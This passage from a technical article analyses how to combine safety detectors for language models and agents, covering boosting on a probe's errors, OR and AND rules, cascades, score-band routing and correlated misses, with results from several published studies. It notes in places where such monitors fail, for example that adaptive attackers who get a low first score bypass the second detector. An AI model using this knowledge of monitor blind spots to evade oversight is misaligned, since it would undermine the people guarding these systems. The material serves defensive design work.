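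A developer considering a second detector could start with the same audit, which takes little effort. Suppose the developer labels 500 exchanges of one kind, all with a score of 0.02. If the scores are accurate, about 10 of the exchanges should be harmful, and chance alone would usually keep the count within about 6 of that. Finding 25 would be strong evidence of an error that a second detector could learn, while 12 would be within the range expected by chance. An auditor that tries 1,000 groupings will find roughly 25 whose counts are more than 6 above the prediction by chance alone. Any pattern it finds therefore has to hold on examples that the search didn't use.

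A failed audit shows only that the auditor couldn't predict the first detector's misses from the information it had, so a second detector with more information might still catch them. If the first detector reads only answers, giving the second one the request as well may help more than a larger model or more training examples.

### Correcting a probe term by term

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained safety probes with a method that closely follows this recipe. Each stage learns a correction to a frozen score, so later stages learn from the errors of earlier ones. But all the stages use the same prompts and activations, and the researchers say the method was inspired by layer-by-layer training of neural networks.

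The starting point is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. It can't represent a case where two activations indicate harm only in combination. The method adds a term for pairs of activations, then one for groups of three, and so on up to five. With z for the activations, averaged over the prompt, the full score is:

score = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, for k = 2 to 5 and r = 1 to 64

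Each term measures the activations along 64 learned directions u, raises the results to the power k and adds them up with learned weights λ. This needs far fewer parameters than a separate weight for every combination of activations. The researchers first trained the linear probe and froze it. They then trained the pair term to minimise the log loss of the linear score plus the pair term, froze it, and did the same for each higher-order term in turn.

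When the probe is in use, it can stop early. After each term, it returns a verdict if the estimated probability of harm is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ. Otherwise, it continues to the next term.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to be deceptive. It has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. They held out a fifth of the training examples as a validation set for choosing the settings. The table gives F1 scores for four guarded models, averaged over five training runs. The neural probe is an ordinary small neural network, trained all at once, with about as many parameters as the full five-term probe.

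| Guarded model | Validation: linear probe | Validation: five terms | Test: linear probe | Test: neural probe | Test: five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |

The corrections raised the test score by between 0.8 and 1.4 points on three models and by almost nothing on Qwen3, although on Qwen3's validation examples they removed over 40% of the gap between the linear probe's score and a perfect one. So the later terms had learned real patterns in the linear probe's errors, but those patterns helped little on the test set. At layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B, the validation score also rose, by 2 points, while the test score fell from 84.47 to 84.42.

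Much of the improvement didn't require boosting. On gpt-oss-20b, the neural probe gained 1.16 of the 1.35 points. On Llama 3.2 3B, a probe that used only pairs of activations and trained in a single stage scored 84.78, higher than the five-term probe. In a separate comparison of layers on that model, a linear probe at layer 12 scored 84.62, also slightly higher than the five-term probe at layer 16. A few tenths of a point is a handful of the 1,700 test prompts, so these results don't establish which probe is best, but they suggest that a developer should try a different layer or a larger single probe before adding corrections.

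The average also hides large differences between kinds of harm. On Gemma, at a different layer from the one in the table, the five-term probe was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information, with a similar gain on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination.

The researchers also took the Gemma probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested them on other datasets without further training. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, the full probe caught 82.2% of toxic prompts, while the linear probe caught 78.7%. The full probe also had a lower false-alarm rate, at 8.0% instead of 12.5%. Both error rates improved at the same threshold, and lowering the linear probe's threshold could not have done that. On text from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the catch rate rose from 85.4% to 90.0%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about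 a third. The corrections therefore carried over well in some tests and poorly in others.

In an ablation, the researchers trained the whole polynomial at once and then used only its first few terms. These shortened versions did not work reliably, while training term by term gave a good probe at every length. This result held across all four models. It supports freezing the earlier terms if the developer wants to stop early, but it doesn't show that freezing makes the full probe more accurate.

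Scores often failed to rise steadily as the researchers added correction terms, and levelled off when they extended the Gemma probe to ten terms. When each term had one direction instead of 64, the corrections often failed to improve on the linear probe, so a second stage can also be too small to learn the residual.

Early exit can prevent the later terms from correcting the linear term's misses. If τ is 0.1, a harmful prompt that scores 0.02 after the linear term counts as confidently harmless, so the probe stops there and lets it through. Such prompts have the most influence on the later terms during training, but those terms never process them in use. With τ at 0.01, the prompt would continue to the next term. On Gemma, the early-exit version often matched the full probe even with a fairly high τ, while using little more compute than the linear probe. This suggests that most of the benefit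 came from prompts the linear probe was unsure about, and that the later terms corrected few of its confident misses.

### Unequal costs of misses and false alarms

Standard boosting treats all errors alike, which is a poor fit for a safety detector. In the example of a million exchanges, the first detector's errors carry half of the total weight after AdaBoost's update, with 49.5% on false alarms and only 0.5% on misses. A second detector trained on these weights would mostly learn to correct false alarms.

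A developer who wants the second detector to catch the first one's misses can give harmful exchanges more weight from the start. If each harmful exchange counts 999 times as much as a harmless one, the two classes start with equal total weight. After the update, the misses carry 45.5% of the weight and the false alarms 4.5%. The starting weights therefore determine which errors the second detector learns to correct.

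The relative cost of the two errors gives a principled way to set the balance. A system should flag an exchange if the expected cost of passing it is higher than the expected cost of flagging it:

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag anything whose estimated probability of being harmful is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. This works only if the estimated probability is accurate.

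The developer can account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm by lowering the threshold or by weighting harmful examples in training. In gradient boosting, counting each harmful example c times multiplies its pull by c, so a miss with a score of 0.02 has a pull of 0.98c. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, this adds ln c to the log-odds of every exchange. For c = 20, that has the same effect as lowering the log-odds threshold by 3.0, and it teaches the detector nothing new about which exchanges are harmful. Weighting changes more in a small model, which can't represent every pattern and has to be less accurate on some exchanges. Making the full adjustment in both places would count the same difference twice.

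Selective sampling has a similar effect. If the developer trains on all 100 misses but only one in every 100 harmless exchanges, harm appears 100 times more common than it is. The second detector's log-odds are then too high by ln 100, or about 4.6. The developer has to subtract 4.6 before using the scores on real traffic, or the detector will flag far too many exchanges.

### Extra weight on errors in larger models

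In 2021, Evan Liu and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a simpler way to use errors, called Just Train Twice. It trains a model briefly, lists the training examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a new model from scratch with those examples counted several times. The first round is short so that the model relies on the easiest patterns, and its errors show where those patterns fail. The method discards the first model, so it amounts to retraining a single model with extra weight on the errors.

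One test of Just Train Twice used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The dataset also records whether a comment mentions groups such as women or Muslims, because detectors can learn to treat these mentions as a sign of toxicity. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 92.6%, but only 57.4% on the worst combination of group and label. Just Train Twice raised the worst figure to 69.3% and lowered the average to 91.1%. A method that used group labels for all the training data reached 69.9% on the worst combination.

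Just Train Twice needed no group labels for training, but the researchers used some to choose settings such as the extra weight. In 2022, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared methods of this kind with simply balancing the number of examples in each class or group, and found that balancing was competitive. They also concluded that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models. A developer looking for an unknown kind of miss has no such labels, so Just Train Twice would probably help them less than it did on CivilComments.

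Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *LLMBOOST*, applied boosting to whole language models. They connected two or more models in a chain and trained each one on the errors of the model before it, while also letting it read that model's internal activations. The tasks were arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, with no safety tests. At every token where the earlier model was wrong, the later model's training included an extra loss:

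−ln σ(β × [ln p(correct token) − ln p(the earlier model's wrong token)])

This loss falls as the later model scores the correct token further above the earlier model's mistake. An ordinary loss on all tokens, weighted by α, keeps the later model from getting worse on tokens that were already right. The system then adds a fraction of the later model's scores to the earlier model's.

If a detector answers only "safe" or "unsafe", the wrong answer is always the other word, so the difference in brackets is the log-odds of the correct verdict. With β = 1, the extra loss is then the same as ordinary log loss. The method would therefore amount to giving the first detector's errors more weight, much as Just Train Twice does, except that it would keep the first model.

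In an ablation with two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, average accuracy on two arithmetic benchmarks was 91.5% with the extra loss and 90.3% without it. Removing the later model's access to the earlier one's activations lowered accuracy slightly more, to 89.9%. The benefit of the extra loss depended on the setting of α. Accuracy was 91.5% with α at 0.90 but 90.4% at 0.80 or 1.00, about the same as without the extra loss. Chen and colleagues reported these comparisons on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain, so part of the 1.2 points may come from choosing the best setting afterwards.

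Chen and colleagues' theory gives the same condition as the residual argument. When the system adds a small fraction λ of a new model's output g to an existing prediction with error e, the squared error changes by about −2λ times the average of e × g. The new model therefore helps only if its output tends to point in the same direction as the remaining error. The theory assumes that each new model meets this condition. In tests on four arithmetic benchmarks, the gains shrank as the chain grew: one Qwen model averaged 77.5%, two reached 80.2%, three 80.6% and four 80.7%. Two models combined by an ordinary vote reached only 78.0%. A single Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, as many as the pair had together, scored 80.1%, so on these tasks correcting a smaller model's errors did about as well as training one larger model.

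## How the two verdicts are combined, and which errors that can repair

Boosting adds the two detectors' scores together, so the second detector can change the first one's verdict in either direction. A developer can also combine their verdicts, flagging an exchange if either detector flags it (the OR rule) or only if both do (the AND rule). Under OR, the second detector can only add flags, so it can correct the first one's misses but not its false alarms, and it may add new false alarms. Under AND, it can only remove flags, so it can correct false alarms but not misses, and it may add new misses.

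### Formulas for the three rules

Let m₁ be the first detector's miss rate and f₁ its false-alarm rate. Four shares describe what the pair does with the first detector's verdicts:

- a is the share of the first detector's misses that the pair still misses.
- b is the share of its correct flags that the pair drops.
- c is the share of its false alarms that the pair keeps.
- d is the share of the harmless exchanges it passed that the pair flags.

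| Rule | Pair's miss rate | Pair's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| OR | m₁a | f₁ + (1 − f₁)d |
| AND | m₁ + (1 − m₁)b | f₁c |
| Sum | m₁a + (1 − m₁)b | f₁c + (1 − f₁)d |

Under OR, all the first detector's flags stand, so b is 0 and c is 1. Under AND, the pair never flags anything the first detector passed, so a is 1 and d is 0.

In the example of a million exchanges, the second detector checks the exchanges that the first one passed. It catches half of the misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges. Suppose the developer instead builds a second detector to check the 10,890 exchanges that the first one flagged, and it clears 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the correct flags.

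| | First detector alone | Second detector added under OR | Second detector added under AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the second detector reads | none | 989,110 | 10,890 |
| Misses | 100 | 50 | 145 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 10,979 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 8.0% | 30.0% |

The OR detector adds about 20 false alarms for each miss it recovers, and the AND detector clears about 178 false alarms for each miss it adds. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, both are worth having, and the developer can run both because they run on different traffic. The system would then have 95 misses and 2,987 false alarms, fewer of each than with the first detector alone.

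When misses matter most, developers tend to use OR. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses several detectors to judge the answers of the AI systems it tests. MLCommons combines their verdicts with a rule that prioritizes a low miss rate and repeatable results. It keeps the exact rule secret so that nobody can use it to get a perfect score.

One way to combine the two scores is to flag an exchange when s₁ + w × s₂ is above a threshold, where s₁ and s₂ are the first and second detectors' scores and w is the weight of the second. One way to choose the weight is to fit a logistic regression to both results, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes for medical tests. In its usual form, this requires both results for every case, so the second detector would have to run on all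 the traffic.

When the second detector's output is added to the first detector's log-odds, confident mistakes are harder to correct than marginal ones. A miss that the first detector scored at 0.02 has log-odds of −3.9, so if the threshold is a probability of 0.5, the second detector has to add about 3.9. For a miss scored at 0.4, it has to add only about 0.4. Under OR, both misses need the same score from the second detector, which makes OR the better choice for misses that the first detector scored very low.

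A sum of the two scores cannot capture every pattern. *GateWatch* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models with probes, gives the example of a decision that depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose an exchange with neither concept has a total of 0 and should pass, so the threshold t is at least 0. If either concept alone should cause a flag, each has to add more than t. Together they add more than 2t, so the sum also flags exchanges that contain both. A developer who needs a rule like this can train a small non-linear model on the two scores.

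### Why separate error rates are not enough

The four shares depend on how the second detector performs after a given verdict from the first, so a developer can't work them out from each detector's overall rates alone. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, the OR pair could miss anywhere from none to 10%, depending on how many of the same exchanges both miss.

The detectors' overall rates give useful limits on the errors that a rule adds. The false-alarm rate of an OR pair lies between the larger of the two detectors' rates and their sum. For an AND pair, *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a lower limit on the catch rate, which is the sum of the two catch rates minus one. Two detectors that catch 90% and 95% therefore catch at least 85% under AND.

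The OR pair above would have a miss rate of 10% × 10%, or 1%, if the two detectors erred independently given the true label, which is a common assumption. Fanshawe and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on a stool test for colorectal cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers. A second test under OR would raise the catch rate from 90% to 99% if the errors were independent, but only to 94.5% if they had a correlation of 0.5. In the data, the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, though a single case is weak evidence.

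Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, the first test wrongly flagged 129, and the second test was also positive for 63 of them (49%). Of the 1,170 patients the first test correctly cleared, the second test was positive for 48 (4.1%). Its overall false-alarm rate was 8.5%, far below its rate in the first group and about twice its rate in the second. Under OR, which flags a patient if either test is positive, the second test added 48 false alarms and found no more cancers. Under AND, which requires both to be positive, it would have removed 66 false alarms but missed one cancer that the first test found.

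*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this pattern as positive dependence, where a second test catches a smaller share of the cases the first one missed than of all cases. Tests can also complement each other, and *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test and an antibody test for the coronavirus. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the PCR test is likely to be negative. Under OR, the two tests detect the illness over more of its course than either does alone. Fitting a second safety detector to the first one's misses is an attempt to get the same effect.

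### The OR rule on the actions of AI agents

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests an OR pair on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a file or sending data over a network. The first detector is a set of 170 hand-written rules. If the rules don't block an action, DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, judges it too, and the more severe verdict stands. Yang combined two existing detectors and did not fit the language model to the rules' errors.

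| | Misses, 300 scenarios | False alarms, 300 scenarios | Misses, 630 scenarios | False alarms, 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Both, under OR | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

On the larger benchmark, misses fell from 22 to 1 out of 344 dangerous actions, while false alarms rose from 4 to 9 out of 188 safe ones. DeepSeek-V3 often flagged routine but unusual commands, such as copying files to a staging server, because it had no information about the project. Yang, an independent researcher, built both benchmarks and had already added rules for scenarios in the larger one that an earlier version got wrong, so the rules would probably miss more on new actions.

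On the smaller benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 missed 2.3% of all dangerous actions but about 15% of those the rules had missed. Based on the published rates, the 15% appears to be one action out of seven, so the difference could be chance, but positive dependence between the two detectors' errors would produce a difference in the same direction.

Both comparisons let the false-alarm rate rise. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses existing safety detectors as alarms for changes in a deployed classifier's traffic, and combines them with OR. The best single alarm caught 46 of 49 test cases, the best pair caught 48, and a third added nothing. The paper warns that these are upper limits, because it didn't tighten the thresholds to keep the total false-alarm rate fixed. A simple correction is to divide the permitted rate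 by the number of detectors, which keeps the total within the limit however their errors overlap.

If F is the highest total false-alarm rate the developer will accept, then d, the second detector's false-alarm rate on passed traffic, can be at most (F − f₁) ÷ (1 − f₁). If f₁ already equals F, d must be zero. In the example, keeping the total at 1% would mean raising the first detector's threshold until its own false-alarm rate was about 0.9%, and it would then miss some harmful exchanges it used to flag. The second detector is worth adding only if it catches more harmful exchanges than the first misses because of the higher threshold.

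### Which traffic to train and calibrate on

Under OR, the second detector's verdict matters only on traffic the first detector passed, so the developer should draw its training examples from that traffic and set its threshold there. The harmful examples are the known misses, and the harmless ones are ordinary exchanges. The first detector passed all of them, so the second can't do well in training by copying or reversing the first detector's verdicts. Under AND, the developer should use traffic the first detector flagged, with the correct flags as harmful examples and the false alarms as harmless ones.

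Training data for an AND detector is easier to get than data for an OR detector, because false alarms are easier to find than misses. A developer with too few misses to train an OR detector can start with harmful exchanges that the first detector caught, then continue with the known misses. The developer should still set the threshold using traffic that the first detector passed.

A second detector calibrated on the wrong traffic can badly misjudge the odds of harm. About 1 in 12 flagged exchanges is harmful, compared with 1 in 9,900 passed ones, which gives log-odds of −2.4 and −9.2. A detector calibrated on flagged traffic would therefore overstate the log-odds for passed exchanges by 6.8, making the odds of harm nearly 900 times too high. This would happen even if harmful exchanges looked the same in both groups and harmless ones did too. Changing the first detector's threshold also changes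 which exchanges it passes, so the developer then has to recalibrate the second.

### The Viola–Jones cascade

In the Viola–Jones face detector, an image patch counts as a face only if every stage accepts it. This is the AND rule applied to many detectors in a row, and the rates multiply:

- cascade's catch rate = product of the stages' catch rates
- cascade's false-alarm rate = product of the stages' false-alarm rates

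Each stage's rates are measured on the patches that reach it. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and accept 30% of other patches give a catch rate of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A stage can therefore accept many non-faces, but it has to keep almost all the faces. If each stage kept 95%, the cascade would find only about 60% of them. Viola and Jones point out in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that machine learning methods usually aim for low overall error, which is a different goal from a very high catch rate.

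The training procedure handles this by setting a target for each of the two rates:

1. Choose the lowest catch rate and the highest false-alarm rate that a stage may have.
2. Train a stage on the faces and the current set of non-faces. Add features until it meets both targets on separate validation images, lowering its threshold as needed to keep the catch rate up.
3. Run the cascade built so far on images that contain no faces. Its remaining false alarms become the non-faces for the next stage.
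4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole cascade's false-alarm rate is low enough.

The non-faces get harder to reject at every stage, because only patches that passed all the earlier stages remain. A later stage therefore raises more false alarms than an earlier one at the same catch rate.

Once any stage rejects a face, later stages can't recover it. Viola and Jones explain that lowering the last stage's threshold as far as possible makes it accept everything, which is the same as removing it, so the catch rate can't rise above that of the stages before it. To find more faces, they have to loosen or remove earlier stages as well. As with Anthropic's probe and larger detector, the later stages can't catch what the first one misses, even if they are trained on more of its errors.

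Running several complete cascades side by side can recover some of these losses. Viola and Jones trained two more cascades in a similar way and took a majority vote of the three, so that two could overrule a wrong rejection by the third. With 10 false alarms across 130 test images, the vote raised the catch rate from 76.1% to 81.1%. With 167 false alarms, it made no useful difference (93.9% for one cascade and 93.7% for the vote). They attributed the modest gain to correlated errors.

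A cascade can still reduce misses if the developer also lowers the first stage's threshold. In the example of a million exchanges, the top-scoring 1% of passed traffic contains 60 of the 100 misses. If the first detector flagged that traffic too, it would catch 960 harmful exchanges and raise 19,821 false alarms. A second detector that cleared 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct flags would leave 88 misses and 3,964 false alarms, compared with the first detector's original 100 and 9,990.

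### IBM's social-bias detector

The closest published example of this design for a safety detector comes from IBM. In *When in Doubt, Cascade*, Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe a small language model (110 million parameters) that they had trained on four human-curated datasets to flag social bias in chatbot output. After deployment, they found that it flagged a great deal of harmless text. Three of them labelled answers from Meta's Llama 2 by hand to find out why.

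The detector's errors came mainly from failing to distinguish use from mention. A text uses a stereotype when it asserts it, and mentions the stereotype when it quotes it in order to reject it. Llama 2 often answered biased prompts by repeating the claim and saying that it was inaccurate, and the detector flagged the repeated claim. The researchers had first suspected that the chatbot's long, evasive answers differed too much from the training data.

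To correct this, the researchers used the language model Mixtral to list about 50 kinds of social bias and write pairs of statements about each. One statement in each pair expressed the bias, and the other discussed the same group without it. After removing duplicates, they had just over 300,000 examples. They trained a second model only on these, so it learned from new examples of the kind of error they had diagnosed, not from the first model's actual errors.

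The cascade follows the AND rule. If the first model finds no bias, the text passes. If it finds bias, the second model decides whether the text uses the biased language or only mentions it, and the cascade labels the text biased only if it uses that language. The main test had 10,396 texts, half of them hate speech and half replies written to counter it. The OR row in the table follows from the other rates.

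| | False alarms | Misses | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 82.4% | 5.0% | 43.7% |
| Second model alone | 36.6% | 4.1% | 20.4% |
| Cascade (AND) | 32.7% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Same two models under OR | 86.3% | 0.8% | 43.5% |

Compared with the first model alone, the cascade cleared about 2,580 false alarms and added about 170 misses. All the harmless texts in this test were replies to hate speech, the kind of text the first model got wrong most often, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary chatbot output would be lower.

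Only 0.75% of the hateful texts got past both models, so the second model also recognised about 85% of those the first had missed. The cascade still missed these texts because it never sent them to the second model. An OR rule, which flags a text if either model does, would have caught them, but it would also have kept all the first model's false alarms.

The results give little reason to keep the first model. Used alone, the second model had a false alarm rate about four points higher than the cascade's and a miss rate about four points lower. Nagireddy and colleagues define average error as the mean of these two rates, which is 20.50% for the cascade, slightly worse than the 20.36% they report for the second model. They print 19.84% for the cascade, which makes it look better than the second model, so either that average or one of the rates must be a misprint. Another model's row in the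 same table has a similar inconsistency.

On a smaller test of 180 texts, the second model alone again had a lower average error than the cascade (28.9% against 32.8%). The cascade was more useful when the second model had little training. When that model was trained on only about 1,000 synthetic examples, the cascade lowered the average error on the large test from 26.3% to 24.4%, but raised it on the small test.

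The researchers also retrained one model on the human-curated data plus the 1,000 or so synthetic examples, which left false alarms at 70.6%. They did not retrain a model on the human-curated data plus all 300,000 examples, which would have shown whether a second model was necessary. The first version of Llama Guard made fewer errors of both kinds (9.3% false alarms and 5.4% misses) than the cascade, but at 7 billion parameters it is about 30 times the size of the two IBM models together.

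### Routing by score band

Nagireddy and colleagues suggest, for future work, a different cascade that would send a text to Llama Guard only when the small detector is uncertain. This is routing by score band, in which the developer sets two limits on the first detector's score. The system passes texts that score below the lower limit, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the second detector for a decision.

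OR and AND are the extreme cases. If the band runs from the lowest possible score up to the first detector's threshold, the second detector reads all passed traffic and the result is OR. If it runs from the threshold to the highest possible score, the second detector reads all flagged traffic and the result is AND. A narrower band around the threshold lets the second detector correct some errors of each kind:

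- miss rate = share of harmful exchanges below the band + share of harmful exchanges in the band × second detector's miss rate there
- false-alarm rate = share of harmless exchanges above the band + share of harmless exchanges in the band × second detector's false-alarm rate there

The second detector does not affect the first term of either formula. If the only passed traffic in the band is the top-scoring 1%, the example's 40 low-scoring misses still pass unexamined, and any false alarms that score above the band remain flagged.

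*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a score band to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scored every request, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judged those with scores in the middle. The language model worked from a fixed prompt and was not trained on the probe's errors. The pair used the language model for less than 10% of requests, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using it for all of them. The pair also missed fewer harmful requests than the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The pair and the language model give identical verdicts within the band, so if the pair does miss fewer, it is because the probe missed fewer outside the band than the language model would have.

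In Yang's experiments with agents, a pilot version consulted DeepSeek-V3 only when the rules returned a warning or asked for a review. It kept about 80% of the full OR pair's reduction in misses and added about 30% as many false alarms. On the smaller benchmark, that would mean roughly 1.7% misses and 4.3% false alarms. The rest of the reduction was lost because the rules had allowed some dangerous actions without a warning, so DeepSeek-V3 never checked them.

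*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares sending a larger model the exchanges with the highest probe scores, the lowest, or those around the median. It notes that its probes are imperfectly calibrated, so the score at which they are least reliable is not 0.5. The median would be a poor guide to the uncertain cases in real traffic, where harm is rare and the median exchange is clearly harmless. A developer can instead measure the error rate at each score on labelled traffic and send the larger model the exchanges in the score range where errors are most common.

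The same paper lists three ways to combine the scores when both models have scored an exchange. Taking the higher score works like OR, since the larger model can only raise the result. Averaging is a sum with equal weights. Replacing the probe's score with the larger model's, as Kramár and colleagues do, means that only the larger model's score determines the verdict.

A band doesn't always improve on one well-chosen threshold. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) simulated a band for a language model that checks an agent's actions before they run. The model first read a short window of actions, then read a longer one if the first score fell in the uncertain band. The band clearly beat a single threshold in only two of six settings, even though the study favoured the band by choosing its limits on the test data. With the shortest possible first window, the best band was empty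 in five of the six settings, so the model never used the longer window.

A score band is less effective against deliberate attacks than against ordinary misuse, because an attacker who gets a low enough score from the first detector never reaches the second. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods, including the band, did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

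## How much a second detector adds

Adding a second detector and flagging anything that either detector flags reduces misses, but so does lowering the first detector's threshold. To measure what the second detector contributes, a developer has to compare the pair with simpler systems that have the same total false-alarm rate and use about as much computing.

### The equal-false-alarm comparison

In the example of a million exchanges, the pair catches 50 more harmful exchanges than the first detector alone and raises 989 more false alarms. Suppose that lowering the first detector's threshold until it raised the same 989 extra false alarms would catch 15 more harmful exchanges. The second detector then adds 35 catches for the same number of false alarms.

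The pair should also beat a single model retrained on both detectors' training data. Otherwise, the improvement may come from the new data rather than from having two models. IBM's second model did about as well alone as in the cascade, which suggests that combining the two models added little.

A second detector as large as the first roughly doubles the computing cost if it reads everything the first one passes. The developer could spend the same money on one detector twice the size. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as c₁ + s × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the two detectors' costs per exchange and s is the share of harmless traffic that the first one sends on. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the larger detector and sends on 5% of harmless traffic, the cascade costs about 5.1% as much as running the larger detector on everything.

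The result can depend on which false-alarm rate the developer picks for the comparison. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found the catch rate at any single false-alarm rate too noisy, so they averaged it over rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The usual summary measure is the area under the whole curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate, but nine-tenths of that curve's range is at false-alarm rates above 10%, which are too high for any chatbot.

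Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of harmless text. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 harmless exchanges, but many published tests use only a few hundred.

### The joint miss rate

How much an OR pair can gain depends on how often both detectors miss the same content. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that read the same input:

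joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two detectors' miss rates on all harmful content, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each detector misses 10%, the pair misses 1% when the errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when both detectors miss exactly the same content.

These figures overstate the benefit of adding a second detector, because the pair can raise up to twice as many false alarms as either detector alone. Suppose each detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, and raising its threshold halves the false-alarm rate but increases the miss rate to 14%. The developer can then run both detectors at the higher threshold and keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

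| Correlation between misses | Pair's misses, up to 2% false alarms | Pair's misses, up to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.67 | 7.0% | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair reduces misses from 10% to 8%, less than half of the apparent gain. At 0.67, it does no better than one detector at its original threshold. The break-even correlation depends on how quickly misses rise as the thresholds tighten. A developer can measure that rise on each detector separately.

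Correlated false alarms help an OR pair, because a harmless exchange that both detectors flag counts only once. Two detectors with false-alarm rates of 1% have a combined rate of 1.99% if their false alarms are independent, but 1.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The ideal second detector would miss different harmful exchanges from the first but flag the same harmless ones. Detectors that differ a lot probably differ in both their misses and their false alarms, so the extra false alarms offset part of the gain from catching more harmful exchanges.

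Alotaibi and Ahmed saw this overlap among seven chatbot safeguards, some of them detectors and others changes to the prompt or to how the model answers. They tested 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. At least one safeguard, running alone, led to a refusal for 60% of the requests, compared with the 81% expected if the refusals had been independent. When all seven ran together, however, the system refused 83%, because the safeguards that alter the prompt or the answer caused refusals that none of the seven produced alone. Detectors that only read text and return a verdict don't interact this way.

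A low correlation between the two detectors' misses doesn't always mean that the second detector is useful. If the first detector misses 10% of harmful content and the second misses 50%, the correlation can't exceed 0.33, and at that value the second detector catches none of the first one's misses. The joint miss rate divided by the first detector's miss rate, m₁, is a clearer measure because it gives the share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses.

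### What fitting to errors does to the correlation

Training the second detector on the first one's misses is meant to make their errors less correlated. In the worked example of Schapire's scheme, the errors were uncorrelated because the second model was wrong as often on cases the first got right as on cases the first got wrong.

Training the second detector more heavily on the first one's misses can make the correlation between their misses negative. Suppose the second detector catches half of the first one's 100 misses, but only 20% of the 900 harmful exchanges that the first one caught. Tested alone, it looks nearly useless, since it misses 77% of all harmful exchanges. But the correlation is −0.21, and the pair misses only 5%. A general-purpose second detector that misses 10% on its own, with a correlation of 0.5, would leave the pair missing 5.5%. A developer who compared only the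 two candidates' separate miss rates would choose the general-purpose one, even though the pair would then miss more.

The developer has to measure the correlation on misses that the second detector didn't train on, or the correlation will look lower than it is. A precise estimate requires a fair number of these held-out misses. If the second detector catches 25 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 36% to 64%.

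The available measurements of overlap come from detectors built separately, so they show how much correlation there is to remove, but not how much of it would be removed by training the second detector on the first one's errors.

### Anthropic's probe and external detectors

An experiment by Cunningham and colleagues meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. They combined three detectors that were trained on the same data, and they did not train any of them on another's errors. One was a probe that read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being guarded. The other two were external detectors, meaning separate language models that read the text of the exchange. The small one was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one was about a third of its size.

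The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The researchers set the threshold of each detector and each pair so that it refused 0.1% of conversations from WildChat. They combined two detectors by taking a weighted average of the detectors' log-odds.

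The probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, better than the extra-small detector and almost as good as the small one. Combining the probe with the small detector worked best, substantially better than either alone. Combining the two external detectors helped only modestly.

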